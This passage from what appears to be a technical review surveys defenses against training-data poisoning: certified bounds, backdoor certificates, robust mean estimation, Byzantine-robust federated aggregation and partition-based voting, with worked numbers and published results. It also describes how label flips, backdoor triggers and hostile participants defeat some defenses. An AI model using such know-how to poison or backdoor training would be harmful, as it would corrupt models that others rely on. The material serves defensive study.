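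Before training, the two limits are equal, because the attacker cannot change the starting values. Each step then proceeds as follows:

1. Calculate the range of gradients that each example could have, given the current limits on the parameters.
2. Work out the highest and lowest batch average that the attacker could cause by replacing up to n examples.
3. Update the limits on every parameter accordingly.

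After the last step, the program checks a test input against all the parameter values that remain possible. If they all lead to the same prediction, no attack within the budget can change it.

If the attacker can replace examples with anything, step 2 must also limit the size of each example's gradient, because a single extreme example could otherwise move the average by any amount. Sosnin and colleagues therefore clip each example's gradient to between −κ and κ for every parameter. Suppose a batch has 1,000 examples, the attacker can replace 10 of them and κ is 0.05 (the numbers are invented). Each replacement changes the sum by at most 0.1, so all ten together move the average by at most 0.001. In a batch of 50, they could move it by 0.02.

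Lowering κ to 0.01 would cut these figures by a factor of five. It would also clip gradients from genuine examples, which tend to be large when the model gets the example wrong, so the model may learn less from unusual but genuine data. Clipping narrows the range of models that the attacker can reach, but a prediction counts towards certified accuracy only if it is also correct, so certified accuracy can't exceed the clipped model's ordinary accuracy. If κ is low enough to spoil training, both accuracies will fall. The certificate applies only to a model trained with clipping.

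Unlike U(θ), this method can be useful when the defender has only the suspect data. If at most n examples in the dataset are poison, replacing them would recover the clean dataset. A certificate that covers n replacements therefore guarantees that the model trained on the clean dataset would have made the same prediction, though that prediction could still be wrong.

The guarantee holds for one starting point, one order of the training data and one set of training settings. The limits can also be very loose, because the calculation assumes that the attacker picks the worst n examples separately for each parameter, although a real attacker must use the same n for all of them. The overestimate grows from step to step, and Sosnin and colleagues often needed larger batches or fewer passes through the data to get a meaningful result. The simplest version typically adds less computation than one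 more training run.

### Exact answers, and why they don't scale

Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, remove this looseness for very small models. They write the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test as one large optimisation problem. Some of its variables are yes-or-no decisions, such as whether the attacker changes a particular example. The solver tracks the most damaging attack found so far and an upper bound on the damage any attack could do. When that attack's damage equals the bound, no attack can do worse and the certificate is exact.

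The models had a single linear layer, and the training sets had between 80 and 320 examples. On 100 synthetic points, with an hour per problem, the solver proved its answers exact only when the attacker could flip fewer than six labels. With more flips it ran out of time, but its upper bound was still valid. Earlier methods of the kind described above gave a certified accuracy of 0% on all of these problems, because they work poorly on such small datasets. Even an unfinished run of the exact method can therefore be more useful than a fast calculation.

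In one experiment, the solver searched for the worst way to disrupt a model that predicted the progression of diabetes. The attacker could alter 50 of the 320 target values by a limited amount. The solver found an attack that made the training loss swing up and down instead of settling, which a bound alone would not have revealed.

Faster computers will extend these limits, but probably not to ordinary datasets. Gupta and colleagues studied an attacker who flips training labels to change the prediction on one chosen input. They proved that deciding whether fewer than a given number of flips could do this is NP-complete, even for linear classifiers. No known algorithm solves every case in a time that stays manageable as the dataset grows, and most computer scientists think none exists.

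The proof turns a well-known hard puzzle into a poisoning problem. The puzzle is to choose as few towns as possible so that every road on a map has a chosen town at one end or both. Each town becomes a training example with a negative label, and each road becomes an example with a positive label that shares one feature with each of its two towns. All the roads also have one extra feature, which is the target input's only feature. Suppose the classifier adds up the weights of the features present. To make it classify the target as negative, the attacker has to give the extra feature a negative weight. A road can then stay positive only if one of its towns has a positive weight, so the attacker has to flip that town's label. The attacker could flip the road's label instead, but flipping the label of one of its towns is always at least as good. The smallest number of flips is therefore the smallest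 number of towns that solves the puzzle, which is two for three towns joined in a triangle.

Some datasets can still be easy to analyse despite this hardness result. Gupta and colleagues calculate a lower limit by dividing the data into small parts, solving each part exactly and adding up the flips. A set of flips that works for the whole dataset also works within each part, so the sum can't exceed the true minimum. A separate procedure gives an upper limit. The hardness result is also consistent with Steinhardt and colleagues' efficient algorithm, which bounds the overall loss for a convex learner rather than finding the exact minimum number of changes that would alter one prediction.

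### Certificates for backdoors

A bound on average test loss does not cover inputs that contain a backdoor's trigger. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, certify individual predictions against an attacker who can change the test input as well as the training data. They separately specify how many training examples the attacker can alter, how far each one can move, whether its label can change, and how far the test input can move.

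The defender trains thousands of models, each on a small random sample of the training data with random noise added, and the models vote on a noisy copy of the test input. Sampling means that many models see little or no poison, and the noise partly hides the changes in any poison they do see. Rose and Oprea use several f-divergences, which measure how different two probability distributions are, to bound how much an attack can change the distribution of these noisy samples. The same bound applies to the votes, because they depend only on the samples.

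Suppose that 100 of 10,000 training examples are poisoned, each model trains on 50 random draws, and the attacker can move each poisoned example by a distance of at most 1 without changing its label (the numbers are again invented). About 60% of the models draw no poison. The simplest of the measures, total variation distance, limits the change in any class's share of the vote:

| Noise level | Can the attacker also move the test input by 1? | Largest change in a class's vote share | Lead needed for a certificate |
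|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 39 points | 79 points |
| 1 | No | 16 points | 33 points |
| 1 | Yes | 45 points | 89 points |
| 2 | Yes | 23 points | 47 points |

The lead has to be about twice the change, because an attack can move votes from the leading class to the runner-up. In the first row, the calculation assumes that any model that draws a poisoned example votes however the attacker wants. Adding noise lowers the required lead, but allowing for a possible trigger raises it again. Doubling the noise offsets about three-quarters of that rise but makes the images harder to recognise, so the models may no longer agree strongly enough to reach the required lead.

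In Rose and Oprea's experiments on MNIST, plain sampling always gave higher accuracy than sampling with noise when there was no poison. The benefit of noise also disappeared quickly as the attacker became able to make larger changes. When poisoned images could move by a distance of 1, the certificates with noise covered substantially more poison than those from plain sampling, but at a distance of 2 there was almost no difference. Adding noise to the labels helped only on tasks with two classes.

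For handwritten 1s and 7s, with both the poisoned images and the test image limited to a change of 1, more than 45% of test images still had a backdoor certificate at 2% poison. An earlier method that added noise but trained on the full dataset could not certify any images above 0.5% poison. Matching the newer result would have required so much noise that its models could no longer classify the images.

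These certificates have a small chance of being wrong, because the defender estimates the vote shares from a finite number of models. Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The certificates also hold only if the attacker alters existing examples without adding or removing any. But the method works for any learning algorithm, including ones too complicated for the parameter limits of Abstract Gradient Training.

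### Settings that respond to the attack

Most of these calculations hold the training settings fixed. One such setting is the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large parameter values that makes a model less sensitive to individual examples. In practice, a defender often chooses this strength after seeing the data, so poisoned data can affect the choice.

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2020), in *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks*, argue that keeping the regularisation strength constant under attack makes a learner look more vulnerable than it is. In their calculation, the defender chooses the strength that gives the lowest loss on a small trusted dataset, while the attacker chooses poison to raise that same loss. As the amount of poison grew, the chosen regularisation became stronger and offset part of the damage. An earlier evaluation by other researchers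 found that regularisation gave little protection, but it used the same strength under every attack.

*Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to another form of regularisation and to deep neural networks. A fixed regularisation strength reduced accuracy without an attack if it was too high, and left the model vulnerable to poisoning if it was too low. Choosing the strength on trusted data gave good results both with and without poison. In the neural networks, the attack could have a stronger effect on the later layers, and using separate settings for different layers helped.

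These measurements do not prove a lower worst-case loss, because the researchers searched for damaging poison with a method that can stop at a local optimum, so a stronger attack may exist. Still, a certificate calculated for one weak setting can be too pessimistic about a defender who would have chosen a stronger one. A certificate can also be too optimistic if the defender chooses the settings using data that the attacker can reach. The attacker may then be able to push the settings in a harmful direction, and a certificate that holds them fixed does not cover that.

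## When estimating an average, how much protection is possible and what does it cost?

Bounds on a classifier's worst-case loss are often loose, which makes it hard to tell how much clean performance a defender gives up for a given amount of protection. Estimating the average of a set of numbers is simple enough that the defender can calculate both exactly. Many training programs also depend on averaging, for example when a server combines updates from several organisations.

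### Contamination and breakdown

In 1964, the statistician Peter Huber proposed a model of bad data that researchers still use. Each observation comes from the distribution of interest with probability 1 − ε, and from some other, completely arbitrary source with probability ε. Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*, apply it to normal data. For single numbers with variance 1, the observations then come from

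$$(1-\varepsilon)\,N(\theta,1)+\varepsilon\,Q$$

where θ is the average that the defender wants to know and Q is whatever distribution the attacker chooses. Here ε is a share of the final dataset, so at ε = 0.1 about 100 of every 1,000 observations are poison. Huber's attacker can only add data, without looking at the clean observations first. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, mostly use a stronger version, in which the attacker inspects the sample and then replaces up to a fraction ε of it.

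An estimator's breakdown point is the share of the data that an attacker must control to push the estimate as far as they like. An attacker can do this to the mean with one observation, so its breakdown point falls towards zero as the sample grows. The median's breakdown point is one half.

A high breakdown point guarantees only that the damage stays finite. If 40% of the data is poisoned, the median of normally distributed data can be wrong by almost one standard deviation, and at 49% by about two. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, argue that classical robust statistics focused on keeping the answer bounded and paid too little attention to how good it was.

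### Mean, median and Huber's compromise

Suppose the clean data are normal with a true average of 0 and a variance of 1, and ε is 0.1. An attacker who puts all the poison at 10 moves the mean by 1, and one who puts it all at 1,000 moves the mean by 100.

The effect on the median depends only on which side of it the poison is on. If all the poison is on the right, the data to the left of the median is all clean and must make up half of the full dataset. In a large sample, the median therefore moves to the point m where 0.9 × Φ(m) = 0.5. Here Φ(m) is the share of a standard normal distribution below m. This makes m about 0.14, whether the poison is at 10 or at 1,000.

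This protection reduces accuracy when there is no poison. The mean of n observations has a variance of 1/n, while the median's is about 1.57/n in large samples, because the median doesn't use how far each observation is from the middle. Its efficiency is therefore about 64%. A defender who uses the median needs about 1,570 clean observations to match the accuracy of the mean with 1,000.

Huber's estimator is a compromise between the mean and the median. The defender chooses a cut-off k and starts from a rough estimate such as the median. Any observation more than k away from the estimate counts as if it were exactly k away. The defender then averages all the observations, with these adjustments, to get a new estimate, and repeats the process until the estimate stops changing. A very large k gives the mean, and a k close to zero gives the median.

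For the observations −1, 0, 0.4, 1 and 10, the mean is 2.08, the median is 0.4 and Huber's estimate with k = 1.345 is about 0.47. Changing the 10 to 1,000 raises the mean to about 200 and doesn't change the other two.

The next table shows the trade-off for large samples of normal data with 10% poison. The third column is the variance of the estimate, multiplied by the number of observations, when the poison must be symmetric around the true average. The last column is the largest shift in the estimate when the attacker can put all the poison on one side.

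| Estimator | Extra clean data needed to match the mean | Worst variance, symmetric poison | Largest shift, one-sided poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | none | unlimited | unlimited |
| Huber, k = 2 | 1% | 1.66 | 0.23 |
| Huber, k = 1.345 | 5% | 1.50 | 0.18 |
| Huber, k = 1.14 | 8% | 1.49 | 0.17 |
| Huber, k = 0.5 | 26% | 1.61 | 0.15 |
| Median | 57% | 1.94 | 0.14 |

Giving up a few per cent of efficiency provides nearly all the protection. With k = 1.345, the estimator keeps 95% of the mean's efficiency and limits the largest shift to 0.18, whereas the mean's shift is unlimited. Using the median instead reduces the largest shift by only another 0.04 but raises the extra data needed from 5% to 57%.

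Huber's minimax result concerns the third column. As *Robust Covariance Estimation for Approximate Factor Models* (2016) recounts, the right cut-off minimises the largest variance among all estimators that move with the data when every observation shifts by the same amount. The cut-off depends on the budget through

$$\frac{2\varphi(k)}{k}-2\Phi(-k)=\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. A budget of 1% gives k = 1.95, a budget of 10% gives 1.14 and a budget of 20% gives 0.86. The efficiency lost on clean data is then about 1%, 8% and 12%. The popular setting of 1.345 is the minimax choice for a budget of about 6%.

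But a poisoner has no reason to keep the poison symmetric. Against one-sided poison, the median has the smallest worst-case shift in the table, so the minimax choice depends on which attacks the defender allows for. All these figures assume the defender knows the standard deviation of the clean data. A defender who estimates it from poisoned data in the usual way may set the cut-off far too high.

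### The error that more data cannot remove

Without poison, the error of a good estimator shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. Diakonikolas and Kane explain why this is impossible under contamination, using two clean distributions that the attacker can make identical.

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 observations are clean, an attacker supplies the other 100, and the true average is either 0 or 0.28. The two bell curves overlap so much that changing the average from 0 to 0.28 moves only about 100 of the 900 clean observations from the left to the right. The attacker adds the 100 that are missing, on the right if the true average is 0 and on the left if it is 0.28, so the defender sees the same distribution in both cases.

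Whatever number the defender reports, it is wrong by at least 0.14 in one of the two cases. A larger sample doesn't reduce this minimum error, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the distribution that both cases share. The median's largest shift is also 0.14, so no estimator can have a better worst-case guarantee than the median in large samples.

In a sample of about 80 observations, the median's ordinary random error is as large as this shift. In any larger sample, worst-case poisoning of 10% of the data moves the median more than random error does.

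The remaining error also depends on what the defender knows about the clean data. For normal data, the error is roughly proportional to ε. If the defender knows only that the variance is limited, the attacker can imitate rare, extreme observations that might have been genuine. Diakonikolas and Kane show that the error is then proportional to √ε, which at a budget of 1% is roughly ten times larger than for normal data, ignoring constant factors. With no assumptions about the clean distribution, the error may have no limit.

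### Many dimensions

A model's parameters or gradients are long lists of numbers, so the defender usually has to average vectors. The obvious way to extend the median to vectors is to take the median of each coordinate separately. At ε = 0.1, each coordinate's median can be wrong by 0.14, and the attacker can cause all these errors with the same poison. In d dimensions the total error can reach 0.14√d, which is 1.4 for 100 dimensions and 14 for 10,000.

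Poisoned points don't have to look extreme. In 10,000 dimensions, a normal observation with variance 1 in each coordinate is about 100 away from the centre. A poisoned point with a 1 in every coordinate is exactly 100 away, so a filter based on distance can't separate the two. Such points move the plain mean by 10 and the coordinate-wise median by 14. The median can therefore do worse than the mean when poisoned points stay within the normal distance.

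Chen and colleagues proved how well the best possible estimator does. Ignoring constant factors, its squared error is

$$\max\left(\frac{d}{n},\ \varepsilon^2\right)$$

The first term is ordinary sampling error and the second is the effect of the poison, which does not grow with the dimension. The coordinate-wise median has a squared error of d × max(1/n, ε²), so its poison term is d times larger. With 10,000 observations in 100 dimensions, the poison's effect exceeds sampling error after roughly 1,000 poisoned points for the best estimator and roughly 100 for the coordinate-wise median.

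Tukey's median achieves the best rate. To score a candidate point, the defender considers every flat cut through it and records the smallest share of the data that falls on one side of any cut. Tukey's median is the point with the highest score. Finding it is NP-hard in general, so it is of little use in high dimensions.

When ε is zero, the formula reduces to d/n, the usual error for clean data. The formula leaves out constant factors, so it can hide the accuracy lost by using a robust method. In one dimension, the ordinary median also achieves the best rate, but it needs 57% more clean data than the mean to reach the same accuracy.

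Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, found the first fast methods whose error does not grow with the dimension. One of them looks for the common direction in which poisoned points have to pull to move the mean far. In the example with 10,000 dimensions, clean data have a variance of 1 in every direction. Along the line from the centre to the poison, the variance of the whole dataset is about 900. The method works as follows:

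1. Find the direction in which the data vary most.
2. If the variance there is close to what clean data would have, return the ordinary mean.
3. Otherwise, discard points that are extreme in that direction and start again.

Koh and colleagues got past a filter that trusted the directions with the most variation. This method instead treats such a direction as suspicious if it varies more than clean data should, so the defender needs to know how much variation to expect. If the defender knows that the data are normally distributed but must learn how all the coordinates vary together, the number of observations needed grows roughly as d²/ε². For 10,000 dimensions and a budget of 10%, that is ten billion observations before any constant factors.

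For some kinds of data, the plain mean is already good enough. *Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex* (2019) shows that the mean achieves the best rate when every observation is a list of proportions adding up to one. Poisoned observations must also take this form, so they cannot be very far from the clean data.

### Attackers who see no data

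The attack with two overlapping bell curves requires the attacker to know something about the true distribution. Beatson, Wang and Liu (2016), in *Blind Attacks on Machine Learners*, studied an attacker who sees neither the training data nor the learning algorithm and knows only the family that the clean distribution belongs to. One example is a person who feeds invented activity to an online service to stop it working out their income or medical history.

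In the "mimic" attack, the poison comes from a distribution that could have been the clean one. If at least half of the data are poison, learning is impossible, as in Charikar and colleagues' example of two equally convincing clusters. With 40% poison, the bound for the mimic attack reduces the effective sample size to 10% of the total, so 10,000 observations are about as informative as 1,000. With 30% poison, the effective sample size is 53% of the total, and below 25% the bound shows no reduction.

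A simpler attack adds uniform noise, and it can work even if the learner knows the noise's exact distribution. If 60% of the data are noise spread over a range of length 1, the effective sample size is at most 27% of the total, although 40% of the observations are genuine. Beatson and colleagues say that their bounds may not be tight, so blind attackers might do more harm. In these results, however, more data still reduces the lower bound on the error, whereas Huber's attacker can keep the error above a fixed level.

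### Averaging updates from many participants

In federated learning, several organisations, such as hospitals, train a shared model without pooling their data. Each one trains the current model on its own data and sends the resulting parameter update to a server, which averages the updates and sends back a new model. A participant with poisoned data will send a distorted update, and a hostile one can send any numbers. Researchers call participants that may do this Byzantine. The attack budget, δ, is now a share of the participants, regardless of how much data each one has.

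The server can replace the average with a more robust rule. Karimireddy and colleagues define what such a rule should achieve. Suppose that at least a share 1 − δ of the updates are honest, and that the squared distance between any two honest updates is at most ρ² on average. A robust aggregator returns a result x̂ whose distance from the honest average x̄ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{x}-\bar{x}\rVert^2\le c\,\delta\rho^2$$

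for some constant c, as long as δ is below the breakdown point. They also prove that an error of the order of δρ² is unavoidable.

If δ is zero, the right-hand side is zero, so the rule has to return the plain average and loses no accuracy. In practice, the server doesn't know that δ is zero. Some rules take δ as a setting, and a server that sets it to 20% may discard a fifth of the updates even when every participant is honest. The definition then allows an error proportional to 20%.

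Medians do not satisfy the definition. If an odd number of honest participants each send +1 or −1 with equal probability, the true average is 0, but the median is always +1 or −1, however many participate. Krum, a widely used rule that selects the one update closest to its neighbours, has the same problem.

Karimireddy and colleagues showed the effect in an experiment on handwritten digits with no attackers. Half the images belonged to one class, a quarter to a second, an eighth to a third and so on. Each of 16 participants computed an update from one image at a time, so most updates came from the two largest classes. Krum and the median-based rules treated the rest as outliers. Models trained with these rules reached only 75% accuracy, the share of images in the two largest classes.

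Karimireddy and colleagues propose centred clipping. The server pulls any update farther than a distance τ from the previous round's result back to that distance, then averages the updates. This is Huber's procedure applied to vectors. If every update is within τ, the result is exactly the plain average. If 5 of 25 participants are hostile, they can move the result by at most 0.2τ in one step. On the unbalanced digits, centred clipping did not get stuck at 75%.

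Its proved guarantee is much weaker than these results suggest. The proof applies only when at most 10% of participants are hostile, and its constant c is 4,000. At δ = 0.1, it allows an error of up to 20 times the typical distance between honest updates. Karimireddy and colleagues say they did not try to make the constant small.

Attackers can also exploit a rule that looks at each round separately by making a change small enough to hide in the normal variation between updates, then repeating it every round. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that no rule without a memory of past rounds can fully prevent this. They propose that each participant send a running average of its recent updates, so that random variation partly cancels out while a steady push in one direction remains visible.

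### When participants' data differ

Honest hospitals may have very different patients, so their updates may differ too. *SpectralKrum* (2025) points out that when updates form several clusters, a median can fit none of them well and Krum can choose an update that represents only one.

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, rate a rule by a coefficient κ. If f of n participants are hostile, the rule's squared error is at most κ times the variance of the honest updates. No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f), which is 0.33 for 4 attackers among 20 participants. In that case, a trimmed mean, which drops the f highest and f lowest values of each coordinate, has a κ of 0.44, compared with 1.33 for Krum and 1.78 for the coordinate-wise median. These three values ignore constant factors.

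These formulas also show which rules lose accuracy when nobody attacks. If f is zero, the trimmed mean drops nothing and its κ is zero, while κ is still 1 for Krum and the median.

Allouah and colleagues reduce the problem by mixing the updates first. The server replaces each update with the average of its n − f nearest neighbours, including itself, and then applies any of the usual rules. If f is zero, every mixed update equals the plain average, so even Krum returns it. Mixing brings the error down to the lowest possible order, but more data from the same participants can't remove the remaining error if their underlying distributions differ.

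Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar (2025), in *ProDiGy*, compared several mixed rules with their own. ProDiGy gives a participant a lower score if its update is far from most others, or if its nearest neighbours are suspiciously alike, which can happen when attackers work together. It discards the lowest scores and takes a weighted average of the rest. In one test, ten participants had very different selections of photographs from CIFAR-10, and the defences were set for three attackers:

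| Rule | Accuracy with no attack | Lowest accuracy in five attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 75.3% | 10.0% |
| Median, after mixing | 77.1% | 11.7% |
| Trimmed mean, after mixing | 77.0% | 10.3% |
| Krum, after mixing | 74.1% | 14.1% |
| Centred clipping, after mixing | 76.6% | 23.7% |
| ProDiGy | 74.7% | 61.5% |

Random guessing would give 10%. None of the defences reduced clean accuracy much here, and some scored higher than the plain average. Ergisi and colleagues don't report how much these figures varied across repeated runs, so differences of a point or two may be chance. On handwriting from different people, where they did repeat the runs, every defence was within half a point of the plain average when nobody attacked.

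The median had the highest clean accuracy in the table but almost no accuracy under the worst attack. ProDiGy's clean accuracy was 2.4 points lower than the median's, but its worst-case accuracy was about 50 points higher. ProDiGy lost more clean accuracy when participants sent running averages, scoring 66.2% against 69.9% for the plain average and 76.9% for the median after mixing. In that setting, the plain average also did better than every defence under an attack that reversed the direction of the hostile updates. These tests allow 30% of participants to be hostile, which may be far more than a real attacker controls.

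A rule can also look safe only because no one has tried the attack that defeats it. In *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026), a method based on the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates) kept at least 90% accuracy under five attacks but fell to 9% under a sixth.

Krum uses only one participant's update, which wastes honest data. *LiBRA* (2026) compares it with Multi-Krum, which averages several of the best updates, while some participants were trying to plant a backdoor. On images without a trigger, Krum's accuracy was about 71% in two groups of tests and Multi-Krum's was about 77%. In a third group the gap was only about 1.4 points. Both methods stopped most of the backdoors. The coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean resisted the backdoors in only 5 of 11 configurations, and attacks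 with two kinds of pixel trigger succeeded at least 86% of the time.

Most such tests divide a standard dataset artificially among many participants. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) instead uses the actual divisions in three medical datasets, each with four or six participants. Some rules do not work with so few participants. Krum needs at least 2f + 3 participants to handle f attackers, so it can't protect four hospitals against even one attacker. A trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest of four values is the same as the median.

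To preserve clean accuracy, a server can give more weight to hospitals with more data. But in one dataset of skin images, a single centre had 53.4% of the training data. A weighted median then always returns that centre's update, even when all the centres are honest, so the other five have no influence and the large centre controls the model if it is hostile.

Malkani also repeated each run without the hostile hospital, to separate the damage done by the attack from the loss of that hospital's honest data. When the largest skin centre attacked, rules that gave every centre equal weight lost 7.5 to 10.4 percentage points because its good data were missing, and only 2.3 to 3.8 points because of its hostile updates. No aggregation rule could have recovered the missing data. The rules that depended on weights lost 16.1 to 25.1 points because of the hostile updates.

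Equal weights had a different drawback. The median-type rules and centred clipping gave less influence to whichever hospital sent the most unusual updates, even if it was honest. In the heart disease data this was the smallest hospital, with 6% of the patients. In the other two datasets it tended to be one of the larger centres, so the rules reduced the influence of some of the honest hospitals with the most data.

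## What does voting among separately trained models guarantee, and what accuracy does it give up?

A robust average limits how far poisoned updates can move one shared model. Another defence trains many models on separate data, so that each poisoned example can affect only one of them, and combines their predictions by vote. Counting the votes gives the defender a certificate that holds for neural networks as well as simpler learners and requires no assumptions about the clean distribution. But each model is trained on only a small part of the data, so it is usually less accurate.

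### From votes to a certificate

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, set out the method:

1. A hash function turns each training example into a whole number, and the remainder after division by k decides which of k parts the example joins. For images, Levine and Feizi simply add up the pixel values.
2. The defender trains one model on each part.
3. Every model classifies the test input, and the class with the most votes is the prediction.

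The part an example goes into depends only on the example itself, so inserting or deleting one example changes only one part and leaves the other k − 1 models unchanged. This works only if training on the same part always gives the same model, so the defender sorts the examples first and fixes the random numbers that training uses.

Suppose that 50 models classify a photograph, with 32 votes for "cat", 14 for "dog" and 4 for other classes. At worst, one inserted example switches one vote from cat to dog, which closes the gap of 18 votes by 2. After eight such changes, cat still leads by 24 to 22. After nine, the vote is tied at 23. Ties go to whichever class comes first in a fixed list, so the prediction survives nine changes if cat is ahead of dog in that list and eight if it isn't. In general, if the leading class has a votes and a rival has b, the number of changes that the prediction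 survives is

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{a-b-t}{2}\right\rfloor$$

where t is 0 if a tie goes to the leading class and 1 if it goes to the rival. The defender calculates r for every rival and keeps the smallest value.

Altering an example counts as two changes because it means deleting the old version and inserting a new one, which may be assigned to a different part. A certificate for eight changes therefore covers only four altered examples.

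As with Abstract Gradient Training, the defender can calculate this certificate from the suspect data alone. If the vote is 32 to 14, the certificate holds as long as the suspect data differs from the clean data by at most eight changes.

The class that wins the vote can still be wrong. If the photograph shows a fox but another class wins, the certificate covers the wrong answer just as it would a correct one. Certified accuracy doesn't count these mistakes as successes, but a defender classifying new images doesn't know which predictions are wrong.

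Voting also gives a limited guarantee against backdoors. If the winning class has a large enough lead on an image that contains the trigger, poisoning did not decide the result. Wang and Feizi (2023) note in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* that this helps only if the trigger would not have fooled models trained on clean data.

### More parts, less data for each model

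If the vote shares stayed the same, 250 models would vote 160 to 70, and the prediction would survive at least 44 changes instead of 8. But each model would have a fifth as much training data, so more of them would be wrong and the lead would shrink. Levine and Feizi measured both effects on MNIST (here with all ten digits), CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, which has 43 classes of German traffic signs. In the table, the certified attack size is the number of insertions and deletions for which half the test images were still both correctly classified and certified.

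| Dataset | Parts (k) | Examples per model | Accuracy of a single model | Clean accuracy of the vote | Certified attack size | Share of training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 | 0.75% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 | 0.85% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 | 0.010% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none | none |
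| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 | 0.051% |
| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 | 0.010% |

On MNIST, increasing the number of parts from 1,200 to 3,000 lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points and raised the certified size by 61. On CIFAR-10, increasing it from 50 to 250 lowered clean accuracy by 14.5 points and also reduced the certified size. With 1,000 parts, the vote was right on fewer than half the images even without an attack, so no attack size could be certified for half of them.

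The best CIFAR-10 result is a guarantee against nine changes in a training set of 50,000, or about one example in 5,600. If the leading class is ahead by a share g of the votes among k models, the prediction survives about gk/2 changes. With m examples per model, this is a share g/(2m) of the training set, which is small when m is large. In the vote of 32 to 14, g is 0.36, so with 1,000 examples per model the tolerated share is 0.018%. A unanimous vote would raise it only to 0.05%.

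Voting can certify predictions against the 3% budget that Koh and colleagues gave their attackers only if each model is trained on no more than about 17 examples. On handwritten digits, voting can make up for the weakness of such models, but on CIFAR-10 it could not do so even when each model had 50 examples.

The certified sizes also assume that the attacker can use the whole budget against each test image separately. A real attacker has to choose one poisoned training set for all of them, so overall accuracy under attack may be higher than the certified figure.

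Levine and Feizi trained the 50 CIFAR-10 models in about a minute and a half each, or 75 minutes total on one graphics processor. The 1,000 smaller models would take about five hours. A defender with several processors can train models at the same time.

### Reusing examples and sampling them at random

The count in Deep Partition Aggregation assumes that every poisoned example moves a vote from the leading class to the runner-up. But some of the models the attacker reaches may already vote for the runner-up, and poisoning those models doesn't help the attacker. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) exploits this by letting each example reach several models.

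The defender splits the data into kd small pieces and trains kd models on d pieces each, so each model is still trained on about 1/k of the data. Each piece goes to d models, so one poisoned example still reaches 1/k of the voters. With k = 50 and d = 4, there are 200 models and each example reaches four of them. Suppose three of the four vote for the leading class and one for the runner-up. Poisoning that piece can close the gap by up to 6 votes, compared with 8 under the original count. The certificate adds up the effects of the most damaging pieces, since the attacker can choose which ones to poison.

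The next table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images correctly classified and certified. The rows with 50 and 250 models use Deep Partition Aggregation, and the other two use Finite Aggregation.

| Data per model | Models | No attack | 10 changes | 20 changes | 50 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 50 | 70.2% | 46.4% | 19.4% | 0% |
| 1/50 | 1,600 | 70.4% | 50.3% | 19.9% | 0% |
| 1/250 | 250 | 55.8% | 44.3% | 34.0% | 13.6% |
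| 1/250 | 4,000 | 55.9% | 46.5% | 37.6% | 15.8% |

Finite Aggregation raises certified accuracy here by up to about 4 points without reducing clean accuracy, but it needs more computing time. At Levine and Feizi's speed, 1,600 models would take about 40 hours on one processor instead of 75 minutes.

The choice between 50 and 250 parts depends on how many changes the attacker can make. With ten changes, 50 parts give higher accuracy both with and without an attack. With 20 changes, a defender who goes by certified accuracy would choose 250 parts and accept about 14 points less clean accuracy. If every attack lowered accuracy to the certified figure, 250 parts would give higher average accuracy only if attacks came at least about half the time.

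Bagging is an older method in which each model trains on its own random sample of the data, so one example may be used to train several models or none. Statisticians use it to improve accuracy, usually with large samples. One recommendation is to give each model half the data. A single poisoned example would then be in the training data of half the models, so a useful certificate needs much smaller samples.

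Random sampling itself makes little difference to how far the poison spreads. For 60,000 examples, 50 labels per model and 200 flipped labels, Levine and Feizi calculate that poison would reach 15.4% of the models with random sampling and at most 16.7% if the training set is split into separate parts. But a bagging certificate has a small chance of being wrong, because the defender has to estimate the vote shares, as in Rose and Oprea's method.

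On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues report that voting among models trained on separate parts of the data certified more than 46% of images against 10 changes and about 34% against 20, with no chance of error. The published figures for random sampling were below 40% and 25%, with a 0.1% error rate. The comparison is not quite even because the certificates for random sampling cover a somewhat broader range of changes. The error rate applies to a test set of fixed size, so the risk grows as a deployed system classifies more inputs.

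### When the attacker can change only labels

Protection sacrifices much less accuracy if the defender can trust the images and doubts only the labels. Every model can then learn general visual features from all the images without their labels, and needs labels only from its own part of the data to learn the classes. Levine and Feizi also assign images to parts without using the labels, so one flipped label affects only one model.

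With this version on CIFAR-10, increasing the number of parts from 50 to 1,000 reduced clean accuracy only from 90.9% to 89.0% and raised the certified size from 25 flipped labels to 392, about 0.8% of the training set. One label per model was enough to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. The defender sorted the unlabelled images into two clusters, and each label was a vote on which cluster was which digit. Clean accuracy was 95.5%, and every correct prediction stayed the same with 5,952 of the 13,007 labels flipped.

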